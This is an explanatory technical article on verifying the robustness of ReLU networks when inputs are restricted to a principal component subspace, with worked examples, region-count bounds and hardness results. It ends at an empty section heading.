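# Verifying Neural Networks on Principal Component Subspaces of Their Inputs

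## Neural network verification and principal component analysis

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot establish this, because each test covers one input and the sets usually contain infinitely many. The proofs require a lot of computation, and tend to require more as the number of input coordinates grows. Principal component analysis is a much older statistical technique that finds the directions along which a dataset varies most, so that a few numbers can approximately describe a data point that originally took hundreds. One simple proposal combines the two by verifying the network only on inputs that a few leading directions can describe.

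### Networks, queries and counterexamples

A ReLU network applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) between affine layers. An affine layer takes a vector x and returns Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. The ReLU replaces each coordinate t of its input with max(0, t). An example in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a single input x and computes max(0, 2x + 1). Its graph is flat up to x = −1/2 and rises with slope 2 after that.

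Larger networks work the same way in more dimensions. Once we know which neurons output zero and which pass their value on, the network reduces to one affine function. The input space therefore divides into polyhedral pieces, called linear regions, with one affine function on each, so the network computes a piecewise linear function. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023, *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*), which is a large part of why verification is hard. A network used as a classifier has one output for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

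Given a network f, a set S of inputs and a property P of outputs, a verification query is the question of whether P(f(x)) holds for every x in S. The answer is no if S contains even one counterexample, meaning an input x for which P(f(x)) is false.

Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so, as Albarghouthi argues, proving that an image classifier is fully correct is unrealistic. Researchers can still specify partial requirements, and the one they have studied most is robustness to small changes. Take an input x that the network classifies correctly and a number ε > 0. The ε-box around x is the set of all inputs y with |yᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i. The network is ε-robust at x if it assigns the class of x to every input in that box. For images, this means that altering each pixel by at most ε cannot change the predicted class. A counterexample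 to ε-robustness is usually called an adversarial example.

ε-robustness concerns one input. A proof for one photograph does not apply to another, so researchers repeat the query for each image they want to check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical competition problem as one classifier, one image, one value of ε and a time limit.

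A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it can decide every query by finding either a proof or a counterexample. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. The competition's scoring suggests that the field values soundness more than completeness. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided problem earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

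### How verifiers reach an answer

It helps to restate the query as a minimization problem. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) show that any property made of linear inequalities can be encoded in extra layers, so that the network has a single output that should stay positive. For robustness, that output is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If its minimum over the ε-box is positive, the property holds. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

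Finding the exact minimum is hard, but a lower bound is often enough, and bound propagation computes one. The version that needs the least computation starts with an interval for each input coordinate and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's value. For an affine layer, the lower end of the new interval combines the lower ends of the inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of those with negative weights. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

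A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows where this goes wrong. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove y > −5. The property is true because a + b = |x₁ + x₂|, which is at most 4, so y is never below −4. Interval propagation cannot prove this because it bounds a and b separately, so it loses the fact that they can never both be positive. It bounds x₁ + x₂ to [−4, 4] and a and b each to [0, 4], which only shows that y ≥ −8.

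A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. When the value t entering a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the straight line u(t − l)/(u − l) lies on or above max(0, t). In the toy network l = −4 and u = 4, so the line is (t + 4)/2. Write s for x₁ + x₂. Then a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−s + 4)/2. Adding these cancels s and gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which proves the property. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 as the lower bound here, which must be a slip, since the input (2, 2) produces −4.) CROWN, a widely used family of methods, carries linear bounds of this kind through all the layers, using a line below each ReLU as well as one above. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain its advantage over intervals in the same way: the bounds remain functions of the original input,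 so they preserve dependencies between neurons.

Even linear bounds have some slack at every neuron whose sign is uncertain, and in a deep network the slack can add up until the lower bound is negative although the true minimum is positive. Bound propagation alone is therefore sound but incomplete, and a verifier that uses only this method should report "unknown" when it can't prove the property.

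Complete verifiers get past this with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds the output in each. One way to split is to cut the input set. If we cut the toy network's input square into its four quadrants, plain intervals suffice. In the quadrant where both inputs are positive, b is zero and a is at most 4, while in a quadrant where the signs differ, a and b are each at most 2. Every quadrant gives y ≥ −4. The other way is to pick a neuron of uncertain sign and treat "its input is at least 0" and "its input is at most 0" as separate problems. If we assume x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then b must be zero, and again y ≥ −4. This only works if the verifier also applies the assumption to the second neuron. A verifier that still bounds each neuron separately gets no tighter bound from the split, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the same difficulty for linear bounds. The remedy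 there is β-CROWN, which uses Lagrange multipliers to build the assumption into the bound computation.

The verifier discards each case whose lower bound is positive and splits the others again. It stops when no cases remain, which completes the proof, or when it finds a counterexample. With enough splits on neurons, every case becomes a linear problem that the verifier can solve exactly, so it must eventually reach an answer, though this can take a long time. With m neurons of uncertain sign there may be 2ᵐ cases, and the robustness problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance. In practice a complete verifier runs under a time limit, and it too may finish without an answer. Kaulen and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN, the tool that placed first in the 2025 competition, as combining linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch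 and bound.

### Principal component analysis

Suppose a dataset consists of N points x₁, …, x_N, each with n coordinates. The first step is centring: compute the mean μ and subtract it from every point. The second is to form the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

an n × n table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The matrix is useful because it gives the variance in every direction at once: along a unit vector v, the variance of the data is vᵀCv.

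The first principal component p₁ is the unit vector that makes this variance as large as possible. The second, p₂, does the same among the unit vectors orthogonal to p₁, and so on up to pₙ. These vectors are eigenvectors of C, meaning that C only scales them (Cpⱼ = λⱼpⱼ). The eigenvalue λⱼ equals the variance of the data along pⱼ, so in practice one computes the eigenvectors and sorts them by eigenvalue, largest first. Nolte and colleagues use "principal component" for the direction, whereas Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, calls the direction a loading vector and uses "principal component" for a data point's coefficient along it.

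The eigenvalues add up to the total variance. The explained variance ratio of the first k components is their share of it:

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ).

Let Pₖ be the n × k matrix whose columns are the first k components. The encoder maps an input x to its k coefficients, z = Pₖᵀ(x − μ). The decoder maps k coefficients back to an input, μ + Pₖz. Encoding and then decoding moves x to the nearest point on a flat k-dimensional surface through the mean, and the difference between x and that point is the residual.

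We choose the first k principal components because they give the smallest mean squared reconstruction error (the average squared length of the residual) of any method that encodes the centred data linearly as k numbers and decodes it linearly. For orthogonal projections, this follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared length of a centred point is the squared length of its projection plus that of its residual. Averaged over the data, the variance we keep and the error therefore add up to a fixed total, so keeping the most variance also minimises the error. The minimum error is λₖ₊₁ + … + λₙ, the variance along the directions we dropped.

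Linear maps that are not orthogonal projections do no better. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a short proof. With any linear encoder and decoder, the reconstructions form a matrix of rank at most k, and by the Eckart–Young theorem, the leading components produce the closest such matrix to the data.

Nolte and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the principal component encoder and decoder are the only ones that reach the minimum. As Plaut notes, one can rotate the k directions within the surface they span without changing the error. The surface is unique as long as λₖ is strictly larger than λₖ₊₁, a condition that *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) states in terms of singular values. A rotation therefore changes the coefficients but not the set of inputs that the decoder can produce.

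For example, the four points (7, 6), (5, 8), (3, 2) and (1, 4) have mean (4, 5). Subtracting the mean gives the centred points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). The first coordinates have variance (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, as do the second coordinates, and the covariance is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The covariance matrix C therefore has 5 in both diagonal entries and 3 in both off-diagonal entries.

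Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). The eigenvectors are therefore p₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 8, and p₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2. The first component explains 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 of the variance.

We encode the point (7, 6) with k = 1. Subtracting the mean gives (3, 1), so the coefficient is (3 + 1)/√2 = 2√2. The decoder returns (4, 5) + (2, 2) = (6, 7), and the residual is (1, −1), with squared length 2. The other three points also have residuals of squared length 2, so the mean squared error is 2, which equals the eigenvalue we dropped. If we had kept the horizontal coordinate and replaced the vertical one by its mean, the error would have been 5.

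The encoding also loses information. In the example, the points (5, 8) and (7, 6) have the same coefficient, so they are indistinguishable once encoded, and the decoder sends both to (6, 7). The least-squares property does not prevent this because it concerns only an average over the dataset from which we computed the components. Individual points, especially new ones unlike that dataset, can lie far from the surface.

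### Why combine the two

Much of the experimental work on robustness verification uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, or 784 input coordinates. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of objects and animals in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 input coordinates.

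These images are tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, but they are already large inputs for a verifier, particularly one that splits up the input set. However, the corners of a digit image are nearly always black, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so both datasets vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Nolte and colleagues show MNIST digits rebuilt from 2, 8 and 16 components, and they judge the 16-component versions faithful to the originals. The number of components needed depends on the dataset and on how much variance one wants to keep, but if 16 coefficients can replace 784 pixels, it makes sense to try posing the verification query over the coefficients. Since the decoder is affine, placing it in front of a ReLU network yields another ReLU network, so the verifiers described above apply unchanged.

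## Restricting a verification query to a principal component subspace

We restrict a verification query by intersecting its input set with a k-dimensional affine subspace, leaving the network and the output property unchanged. The first k principal components give the subspace's directions but not its position, so we also have to choose a point for it to pass through. The two obvious candidates are the data mean μ and the input x whose robustness we want to check.

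### The anchor point

The subspace through the mean is

M = {μ + Pₖz : z ∈ ℝᵏ}.

This is the set of inputs that the decoder can produce. It contains the mean and the reconstruction of every data point, but it only contains a data point itself if the residual of that point is zero. The subspace through x is

U(x) = {x + Pₖw : w ∈ ℝᵏ}.

The affine subspace through x contains every input we can reach from x by adding multiples of the first k principal components. All of these inputs have the same residual as x, so in an image, any detail the components cannot represent stays the same while the rest can change.

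M and U(x) are parallel, and they coincide exactly when x has zero residual. Nolte and colleagues define U(x) and then equate it with the set of inputs that the decoder produces, which is only correct in that case. The earlier example with four data points shows why the difference matters. The mean was (4, 5) and the first component was (1, 1)/√2, so M is the line (4 + t, 5 + t). If x is the data point (7, 6), then U(x) is the line (7 + t, 6 + t). On M the second coordinate always exceeds the first by 1, so every point of M differs from (7, 6) by at least 1 in some coordinate. For any ε below 1, the ε-box around x therefore contains no point of M, and a robustness query on their intersection would hold trivially because there would be no inputs to check.

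The ε-box around x meets M only if some choice of k coefficients reproduces every coordinate of x to within ε. Principal component analysis only makes the squared error small on average over a dataset, which is a much weaker property, so we should expect many images to fail this test when ε is small. Centering the box on the reconstruction of x avoids the problem, but the query is then about a different image, which the network may classify differently. U(x) is the right subspace for verifying the robustness of x itself. M is more useful for questions about decoded images, such as whether the network gives the same class to every image whose coefficients lie in a certain range.

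### The restricted set

For an input y on U(x), the difference y − x equals Pₖw. The restricted set, which is the part of U(x) inside the ε-box, therefore consists of the inputs x + Pₖw whose coefficients satisfy

−ε ≤ (Pₖw)ᵢ ≤ ε for i = 1, …, n.

The weighted sum of the k components may not change any pixel by more than ε. This gives two linear inequalities per pixel, so 2n inequalities in k variables, or 1,568 for an MNIST image regardless of k. Together they define a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, in the space of coefficients. The region is bounded because Pₖ preserves lengths, so the coefficient vector w can't be longer than ε√n, the length of the longest change the ε-box allows.

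The input x does not appear in these inequalities, so the same polytope applies to every image and we only have to compute it once for given ε and k. Some inequalities are also redundant. A pixel that is black in every image of the dataset has no variance, so its entry is zero in every component with a positive eigenvalue. If the first k components all have positive eigenvalues, both of that pixel's inequalities hold for any w.

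Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but the ε-box around an image with black pixels also contains points with negative pixel values, which Nolte and colleagues keep. To exclude them, we would replace the limits for pixel i with −min(ε, xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). A black pixel could then only become brighter, so (Pₖw)ᵢ ≥ 0 would have to hold at every black pixel. Suppose k = 1 and the component is positive at one black pixel and negative at another. Then only w = 0 satisfies both constraints, and the restricted set contains only the image x. The same happens for larger k once there are enough black pixels with different combinations of signs. MNIST images are mostly black, so I expect this stricter definition would leave very little to verify on them.

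### Boxes inside and around the polytope

Some verifiers accept arbitrary linear constraints on the inputs and can use the polytope as it is. Others require one interval for each input, so we have to replace the polytope with a box of coefficients that either contains it or fits inside it.

For the outer box, note that the components are orthogonal unit vectors, so we can recover each coefficient from the change it helped to produce: wⱼ = pⱼᵀ(y − x). Each coordinate of y − x is at most ε in absolute value, and therefore

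|wⱼ| ≤ ε‖pⱼ‖₁,

where ‖pⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of pⱼ. Nolte and colleagues prove this bound and use the largest of the k values for all coefficients. For a unit vector with n entries the sum cannot exceed √n, which is 28 for MNIST, and they computed a maximum of about 20 over the first six components. The outer box is then about 20ε wide on either side of zero. The argument never uses the assumption that y lies on U(x), so the bound holds for every input in the ε-box. On U(x) alone it can be loose, and we can find the tightest outer box by maximising each wⱼ over the polytope, which takes k linear programs.

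For the inner box, suppose every coefficient is at most δ in absolute value. Pixel i then changes by at most δ times the sum of |(pⱼ)ᵢ| over the k components. If r is the largest such sum over all pixels, then δ = ε/r is the largest value that keeps every pixel within its limit. The squares of the k entries at any pixel add up to at most 1, so r is at most √k, and a box with δ = ε/√k always fits.

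Suppose the images have four pixels and the components are p₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and p₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. The first two pixels change by (w₁ + w₂)/2 and the other two by (w₁ − w₂)/2, so the polytope is the diamond |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 2ε. The absolute values of each component's entries sum to 2, so the outer box is the square with |w₁| and |w₂| at most 2ε. At each pixel, the absolute values of the two components' entries sum to 1, so the inner box is the square with |w₁| and |w₂| at most ε. The diamond has twice the area of the inner square and half the area of the outer square. At the corner (2ε, 2ε) of the outer square, the first two pixels change by 2ε, twice the query's limit of ε.

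| Set of coefficients | What a proof covers | What a counterexample is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Inner box | Part of the restricted set | It lies within ε of x |
| Polytope | The whole restricted set | It lies within ε of x |
| Outer box | The whole restricted set and some inputs outside the ε-box | It may change a pixel by more than ε |

It makes sense to look for counterexamples in the inner box and attempt proofs on the outer one. If the verifier finds a counterexample in the outer box, we decode it and check whether any pixel differs from x by more than ε. If none does, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise the query on the restricted set is still unresolved, and the verifier has to continue with a smaller set. Branch and bound can do this with little modification. When it splits the outer box, it can discard any piece on which some pixel is certain to change by more than ε.

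### Merging the decoder with the first layer

The verifier also needs a network that takes coefficients as its input. Suppose the first affine layer of the original network computes Wx + b. At the point x + Pₖw it computes

W(x + Pₖw) + b = (WPₖ)w + (Wx + b).

This is again an affine layer, with weight matrix WPₖ and constant vector Wx + b, and the remaining layers are unchanged. Moving to another image on the same network therefore changes only the constant vector. If we anchor the subspace at the mean instead of at x, the weight matrix is the same and the constant vector is Wμ + b.

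With 784 pixels and ten neurons in the first layer, W has 7,840 entries, while WPₖ with k = 6 has 60. The number of neurons stays the same, and so does the number of ReLUs on which a verifier might have to split. But the input set is smaller, so more of the neurons may have a fixed sign over it.

For a verifier that uses plain intervals, multiplying the decoder matrix into the network's first layer can give tighter bounds than putting the decoder in front as a separate layer. Along the component (1, 1)/√2, for example, both coordinates always move by the same amount, so x₁ − x₂ is constant and a neuron that computes it has a merged weight of zero. With a separate decoder, interval propagation bounds the two coordinates separately, so for |w| ≤ δ its bounds allow the difference to vary by √2δ in either direction. Linear bounds such as those in CROWN avoid this because they compose affine layers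 exactly.

The merged network and the original give identical outputs only in exact arithmetic. A computer rounds the entries of WPₖ, so it is prudent to decode any counterexample and run it through the original network before relying on it.

### Typed Affine Decision Structures

A standard verifier that refutes robustness usually returns one counterexample, but Nolte and colleagues wanted to describe all of them. They used the Typed Affine Decision Structure (TADS), a representation from *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023). A TADS is a decision graph that computes exactly the same function as a ReLU network. Each inner node tests a linear inequality on the input, and each leaf holds an affine function. To evaluate the graph, we start at the root, follow the test results to a leaf and apply that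 leaf's function to the original input. The graph is "typed" because each affine function has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, which must match when we compose two graphs.

Schlüter and colleagues construct the graph by running the network on an unspecified input. An affine layer updates the affine function computed so far. A ReLU creates a branch, with one successor for when its input is at least zero and one for when it is negative. Everything computed earlier on a branch is affine in the original input, so each ReLU's test is a linear inequality in that input.

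The running example is a network for |x₁ − x₂|, which adds max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Its two neurons produce four paths. One path requires both differences to be negative, which is impossible. Another requires both to be at least zero, which only happens when x₁ = x₂, where the output is 0. The function needs only one test, with x₁ − x₂ at one leaf and x₂ − x₁ at the other.

Removing impossible paths is essential because the number of paths can double with every neuron. If the tests above a node already determine its outcome, the node is redundant and its incoming edges can go straight to the correct successor. Schlüter and colleagues detect redundant nodes with SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once.

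The other operation we need is composition. To apply a graph t₂ to the output of a graph t₁, we replace each leaf of t₁ by a copy of t₂ and rewrite the tests and leaves of that copy in terms of the original input. The notation is t₁ ⋈ t₂, with the first graph applied first. (Nolte and colleagues state the order the wrong way round in their theorem on composition, but they use it correctly afterwards.)

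Precondition projection, which restricts a graph to a polyhedral input set S, is a composition of this kind. A small graph tests the inequalities of S in turn. It returns the input unchanged if they all hold and a symbol for "undefined" otherwise. Composing this graph with the network's graph t gives a graph that computes the network's function on S and is undefined elsewhere. We then delete the paths that end in "undefined", along with every test that S already decides. For instance, if a neuron is positive throughout S, we delete the node that tests it.

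The restricted set is simpler to describe for the merged network, which takes k coefficients as input. S is then the polytope or one of its boxes, and a box needs only 2k inequalities. Describing the set as U(x) ∩ ε-box in the original n coordinates would take n − k equations for the subspace alone.

The graph still returns scores, so we then compose it with a graph for argmax, the function that returns the number of the class with the highest score. The argmax graph compares the first two scores, then the larger of them with the third, and so on. With ten classes, each path contains nine comparisons, and 45 nodes suffice if we merge identical subgraphs. Unlike a ReLU network, whose output is continuous, a decision graph can represent argmax's jumps from one class to another. A final composition replaces the class numbers with 1 for the class of x and 0 for all others.

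The network gives every input in S the class of x exactly when no feasible path leads to 0, in which case the graph collapses to a single node. Otherwise, the tests along each feasible path to 0 define a polyhedron of misclassified inputs, and the union of these polyhedra is the set of all counterexamples in S. We can find a counterexample by solving the inequalities along one of these paths. To find the counterexample closest to x, we can solve a linear program for each path, minimising the largest pixel change, and keep the smallest result.

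Nolte and colleagues demonstrate this on an MNIST image of a 9, using a network with five layers of ten neurons. They let both coefficients vary by up to 0.3, and the graph divides the resulting square into polygons, one for each path. The network misclassifies some of the polygons near the original image. A counterexample from one of them looks almost the same as the original, but the network classifies it as a 5. Because this network takes only the two coefficients as input, the experiment shows how the graph works but not how well the restriction works on an ordinary classifier, which takes the full image.

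A TADS describes its network completely, but it can be exponentially larger than the network. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers based on SMT solving scale better, so someone who only needs a yes-or-no answer has little reason to build a TADS. The group has continued to develop the approach in a software library, *affinitree* by Schlüter, Feider and Nolte, which includes a test network that takes the first seven principal components of MNIST as its input. In the thesis *Towards formal explainability*, Schlüter (2025) presents the conversion from network to TADS as a change from data flow, which suits graphics cards, to control flow, which suits formal analysis.

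### What carries over to the original network

The restricted set is a subset of the ε-box, so any counterexample in it also disproves the ε-robustness of the original network. However, a proof that the subset contains no counterexamples does not establish robustness on the full box. When k is smaller than n, the subset has zero volume inside the box, so the proof does not cover almost all of the inputs in the original query. Nolte and colleagues note that no choice of range for the coefficients lets the method prove that the full box contains no adversarial examples.

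The minimum score over the restricted set is never lower than the minimum over the ε-box, but it can be much higher. A positive lower bound on the score over the restricted set therefore does not determine the sign of the minimum over the ε-box.

Bound propagation produces valid proofs, but when it fails to find one, it leaves open whether the network is robust. Running an incomplete verifier like this on a restricted set adds a second weakness, because a proof then establishes robustness only on the subspace.

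Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, had already used a simpler restriction around a chosen input. They vary only the coordinates whose values are furthest from the layer's average, reasoning that changes there are more likely to alter the class, and hold the others fixed. In the input layer, this restricts the query to a subspace defined by coordinate axes instead of principal components, so the restricted set is already a box and needs no approximation.

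Huang and colleagues' method searches the region in discrete steps. They prove that if the network is safe on the whole region, it is safe under any set of steps. The converse requires steps so fine that the search cannot miss a change of class between neighbouring points, and they concede that computing such steps is impractical. In principle, a fine enough grid could still establish safety on the whole region, but it would not test changes to the coordinates they hold fixed. Similarly, refining a search within U(x) cannot test changes along the discarded directions.

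### A three-input example

A network with three inputs is enough to show how far a restricted proof can be from the truth. Let the dataset consist of (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and let the network compute the score

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 10·max(0, x₃),

where a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The scores of the two data points are 2 and −2, so the network separates them correctly.

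The mean is zero and the eigenvalues are 2, 0 and 0, so the first component, p₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, has an explained variance ratio of 100%. Both data points have zero residual, so M and U(x) are the same line and the choice of anchor point makes no difference.

For x = (1, 1, 0) and ε = 0.3, the inputs on the line are (1 + t, 1 + t, 0), where t = w/√2, and the ε-box limits t to between −0.3 and 0.3. The third coordinate is always zero, so the score is 2 + 2t. Its minimum is 1.4, at t = −0.3, so the network is provably robust on the restricted set.

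Over the full ε-box, the third coordinate can also vary. The lowest score is f(0.7, 0.7, 0.3) = 0.7 + 0.7 − 3 = −1.6, so the original network is not 0.3-robust at x. Changing the third coordinate alone is enough to make the score negative, since f(1, 1, 0.3) = −1.

The merged network loses the information about x₃ because the weight that connects w to the neuron max(0, x₃) is the third entry of p₁, which is zero. The neuron therefore outputs 0 for every w, and its factor of −10 has no effect. A TADS loses the same information. On the full box, it has to test the sign of x₃, and its paths to the wrong class describe the inputs with x₁ + x₂ < 10x₃. On the line, that test is redundant, and the graph reduces to one node for the correct class.

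The restricted query also overstates the robust radius by a factor of six. On the line, the minimum score is 2 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 1. Over the full box, it is 2 − 12ε, which is positive only for ε below 1/6. Replacing −10 with a more negative number would increase the overstatement without limit, without changing the data, the component or the restricted proof.

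## How much fewer input dimensions reduce the cost

A complete verifier divides its query into pieces and solves each one, so its running time is roughly the number of pieces multiplied by the time per piece. Restricting the query to k principal components mostly reduces the number of pieces. Apart from the first layer, the network is as large as before, so each piece takes nearly as long to solve. This can severely limit how many pieces a verifier can solve. On one of the MNIST networks that Bunel and colleagues verified, which has 4,804 ReLUs, a single linear program took more than two seconds, so a verifier can solve fewer than 1,800 such programs in an hour.

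### Counting linear regions

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron switches on or off where its input equals zero, and these points form a hyperplane. Together, the m hyperplanes cut the input space into the network's linear regions. A k-dimensional subspace meets each hyperplane in a flat set of dimension k − 1, such as a line in a plane or a point on a line. (If the subspace runs parallel to the hyperplane, the neuron never changes sign on it.) The number of regions in the subspace is therefore at most the number that m hyperplanes can make in k dimensions:

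R(m, k) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from m.

We can derive this sum by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. The first m − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most R(m − 1, k − 1) pieces, because it has k − 1 dimensions. Each piece divides one existing region in two, so R(m, k) = R(m − 1, k) + R(m − 1, k − 1). The sum above satisfies this equation by Pascal's rule. For example, three lines in a plane make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions.

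With 50 neurons, there are at most 1,276 regions for k = 2 and about 18.3 million for k = 6. Once k reaches 50, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which is the number of ways to assign a sign to each neuron. At most 1,276 of these combinations can occur in a plane, so a verifier can skip the rest if it detects early that they are impossible.

Deeper networks can have more regions. Within one region of the first hidden layer, the inputs to the second layer's neurons are affine functions of the original input, so these neurons cut the region with hyperplanes again. Each hidden layer can therefore multiply the number of regions by up to R(m, k). A network with ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 hidden layers and an output layer) has at most R(m, k)^(ℓ−1) regions. For fixed k and ℓ, this bound grows like m^((ℓ−1)k).

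| k | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | Two hidden layers of 50 neurons | One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2,601 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.6 million | 500,501 |
| 6 | 18.3 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 13.4 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 × 10¹³⁹ |

These are upper limits for the whole subspace. A restricted query concerns only a small polytope in it, which many of the hyperplanes miss.

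A TADS has to represent every region in the restricted set, so its size roughly indicates how many regions occur in practice. The graphs that Nolte and colleagues built reportedly had 51 nodes for k = 2 and about 4,600 for k = 6, each for a single input. Their two-coefficient example used a network with five hidden layers of ten neurons, which could in theory have up to 56⁵ regions in a plane, or about 551 million. The actual graphs are far smaller than that limit, but a ninetyfold increase for four extra dimensions is still steep. One input for each k is too little data to estimate a growth rate.

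### Why the dependence on dimension is hard to avoid

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than listing the regions. They asked whether verification becomes easy when the input has few dimensions, partly because real data are commonly assumed to lie near a low-dimensional surface.

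The obvious algorithm keeps a list of regions, each with its linear inequalities and the affine function that the network computes there. For each hidden layer, it cuts every region along the hyperplanes of that layer's neurons and uses linear programming to discard pieces with no volume. When the list is complete, it solves a few more linear programs per region to check the output property on the part of the region that lies in the input set. The input set can be any polyhedron, so the algorithm can decide a query on the coefficient polytope exactly. Its running time is m^((ℓ−1)k) multiplied by a polynomial in s, the number of bits needed to write down the query.

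For fixed depth and k, this running time is polynomial, but its degree rises with k. Fixed-parameter tractability in k is a more useful property. It means that some algorithm solves the problem in time g(k)·s^c, where g may be any function but the exponent c does not depend on k. With s = 1,000 and k = 10, a running time of 2ᵏ·s² is about a billion steps, while sᵏ is 10³⁰.

A problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable if it is W[1]-hard, meaning that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in a large class called W[1]. Most researchers believe that this is impossible, much as they believe that P differs from NP. They believe that the classes W[2], W[3] and so on are harder still. Froese and colleagues study whether some input makes a network's output positive, which is a verification query with the answer reversed. They prove that for networks with ℓ layers,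 this question is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension, so one hidden layer is enough for W[1]-hardness.

The proof for one hidden layer translates a question about graphs into a network. Suppose each node of a graph has one of k colours. We want to know whether there are k nodes, one of each colour, such that each has an edge to all the others. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node of that colour. Each node has its own whole number, and the network adds up two kinds of terms:

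- For each colour, a term that equals 1 when the input is the number of a node of that colour and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/8.
- For each pair of colours, a term that equals 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum of two nodes joined by an edge, and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/4.

The node numbers come from a set in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of an edge's two node numbers identifies the edge. The terms can all equal 1, giving an output of k + k(k − 1)/2, only if the graph contains the nodes we want. Otherwise the output is always at least 1 lower.

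Suppose a graph has red nodes numbered 1 and 2, blue nodes numbered 4 and 8, and a single edge between 1 and 8. The possible sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10, so the edge term has one peak, at 9. At the input (1, 8), all three terms equal 1 and the output is 3. If we delete the edge, the output never exceeds 2. A verifier that can distinguish these cases solves the graph problem, and the network needs only k inputs for k colours.

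The same construction gives a lower limit on the running time if we assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses each contain three literals, needs time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, no algorithm can decide whether the output is ever positive in time g(k)·s^o(k), where o(k) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than k. For a fixed depth, the enumeration algorithm's exponent is proportional to k, so the algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. Halving the exponent would still reduce 10³⁰ steps to 10¹⁵, and Froese and colleagues leave open whether such an improvement is possible.

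The hardness result still holds when the inputs lie in a box, and it also applies to estimating the network's maximum to within any constant factor. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with one input dimension, because the early layers can extract the digits of one number and pass them on as if they were separate inputs. Restricting the inputs to one principal component therefore guarantees little if the network is very deep.

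For k = 2 and a shallow network, enumeration is practical because a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons creates at most about half a million regions, each requiring only a small linear program. For k = 10, the running time is still polynomial in theory, but there can be 2.7 × 10²³ regions, far too many to list, so a verifier can succeed only if the query involves a tiny fraction of them. At k = 100, the polynomial-time guarantee is useless. Reducing 784 dimensions to 100 may help a verifier in practice, but no worst-case result guarantees it.

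These results concern the hardest networks of a given size. The proofs use networks that look for cliques in graphs, which classifiers are not trained to do. However, it is difficult to say what makes trained networks easier to verify. The construction for one hidden layer uses only small weights, and each neuron depends on at most two inputs, so small weights and sparse connections are not enough to make verification easy. Froese and colleagues do not know of a natural condition that would keep the number of regions small, or whether networks trained on real data would satisfy such a condition.

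### Exact results on lines and planes

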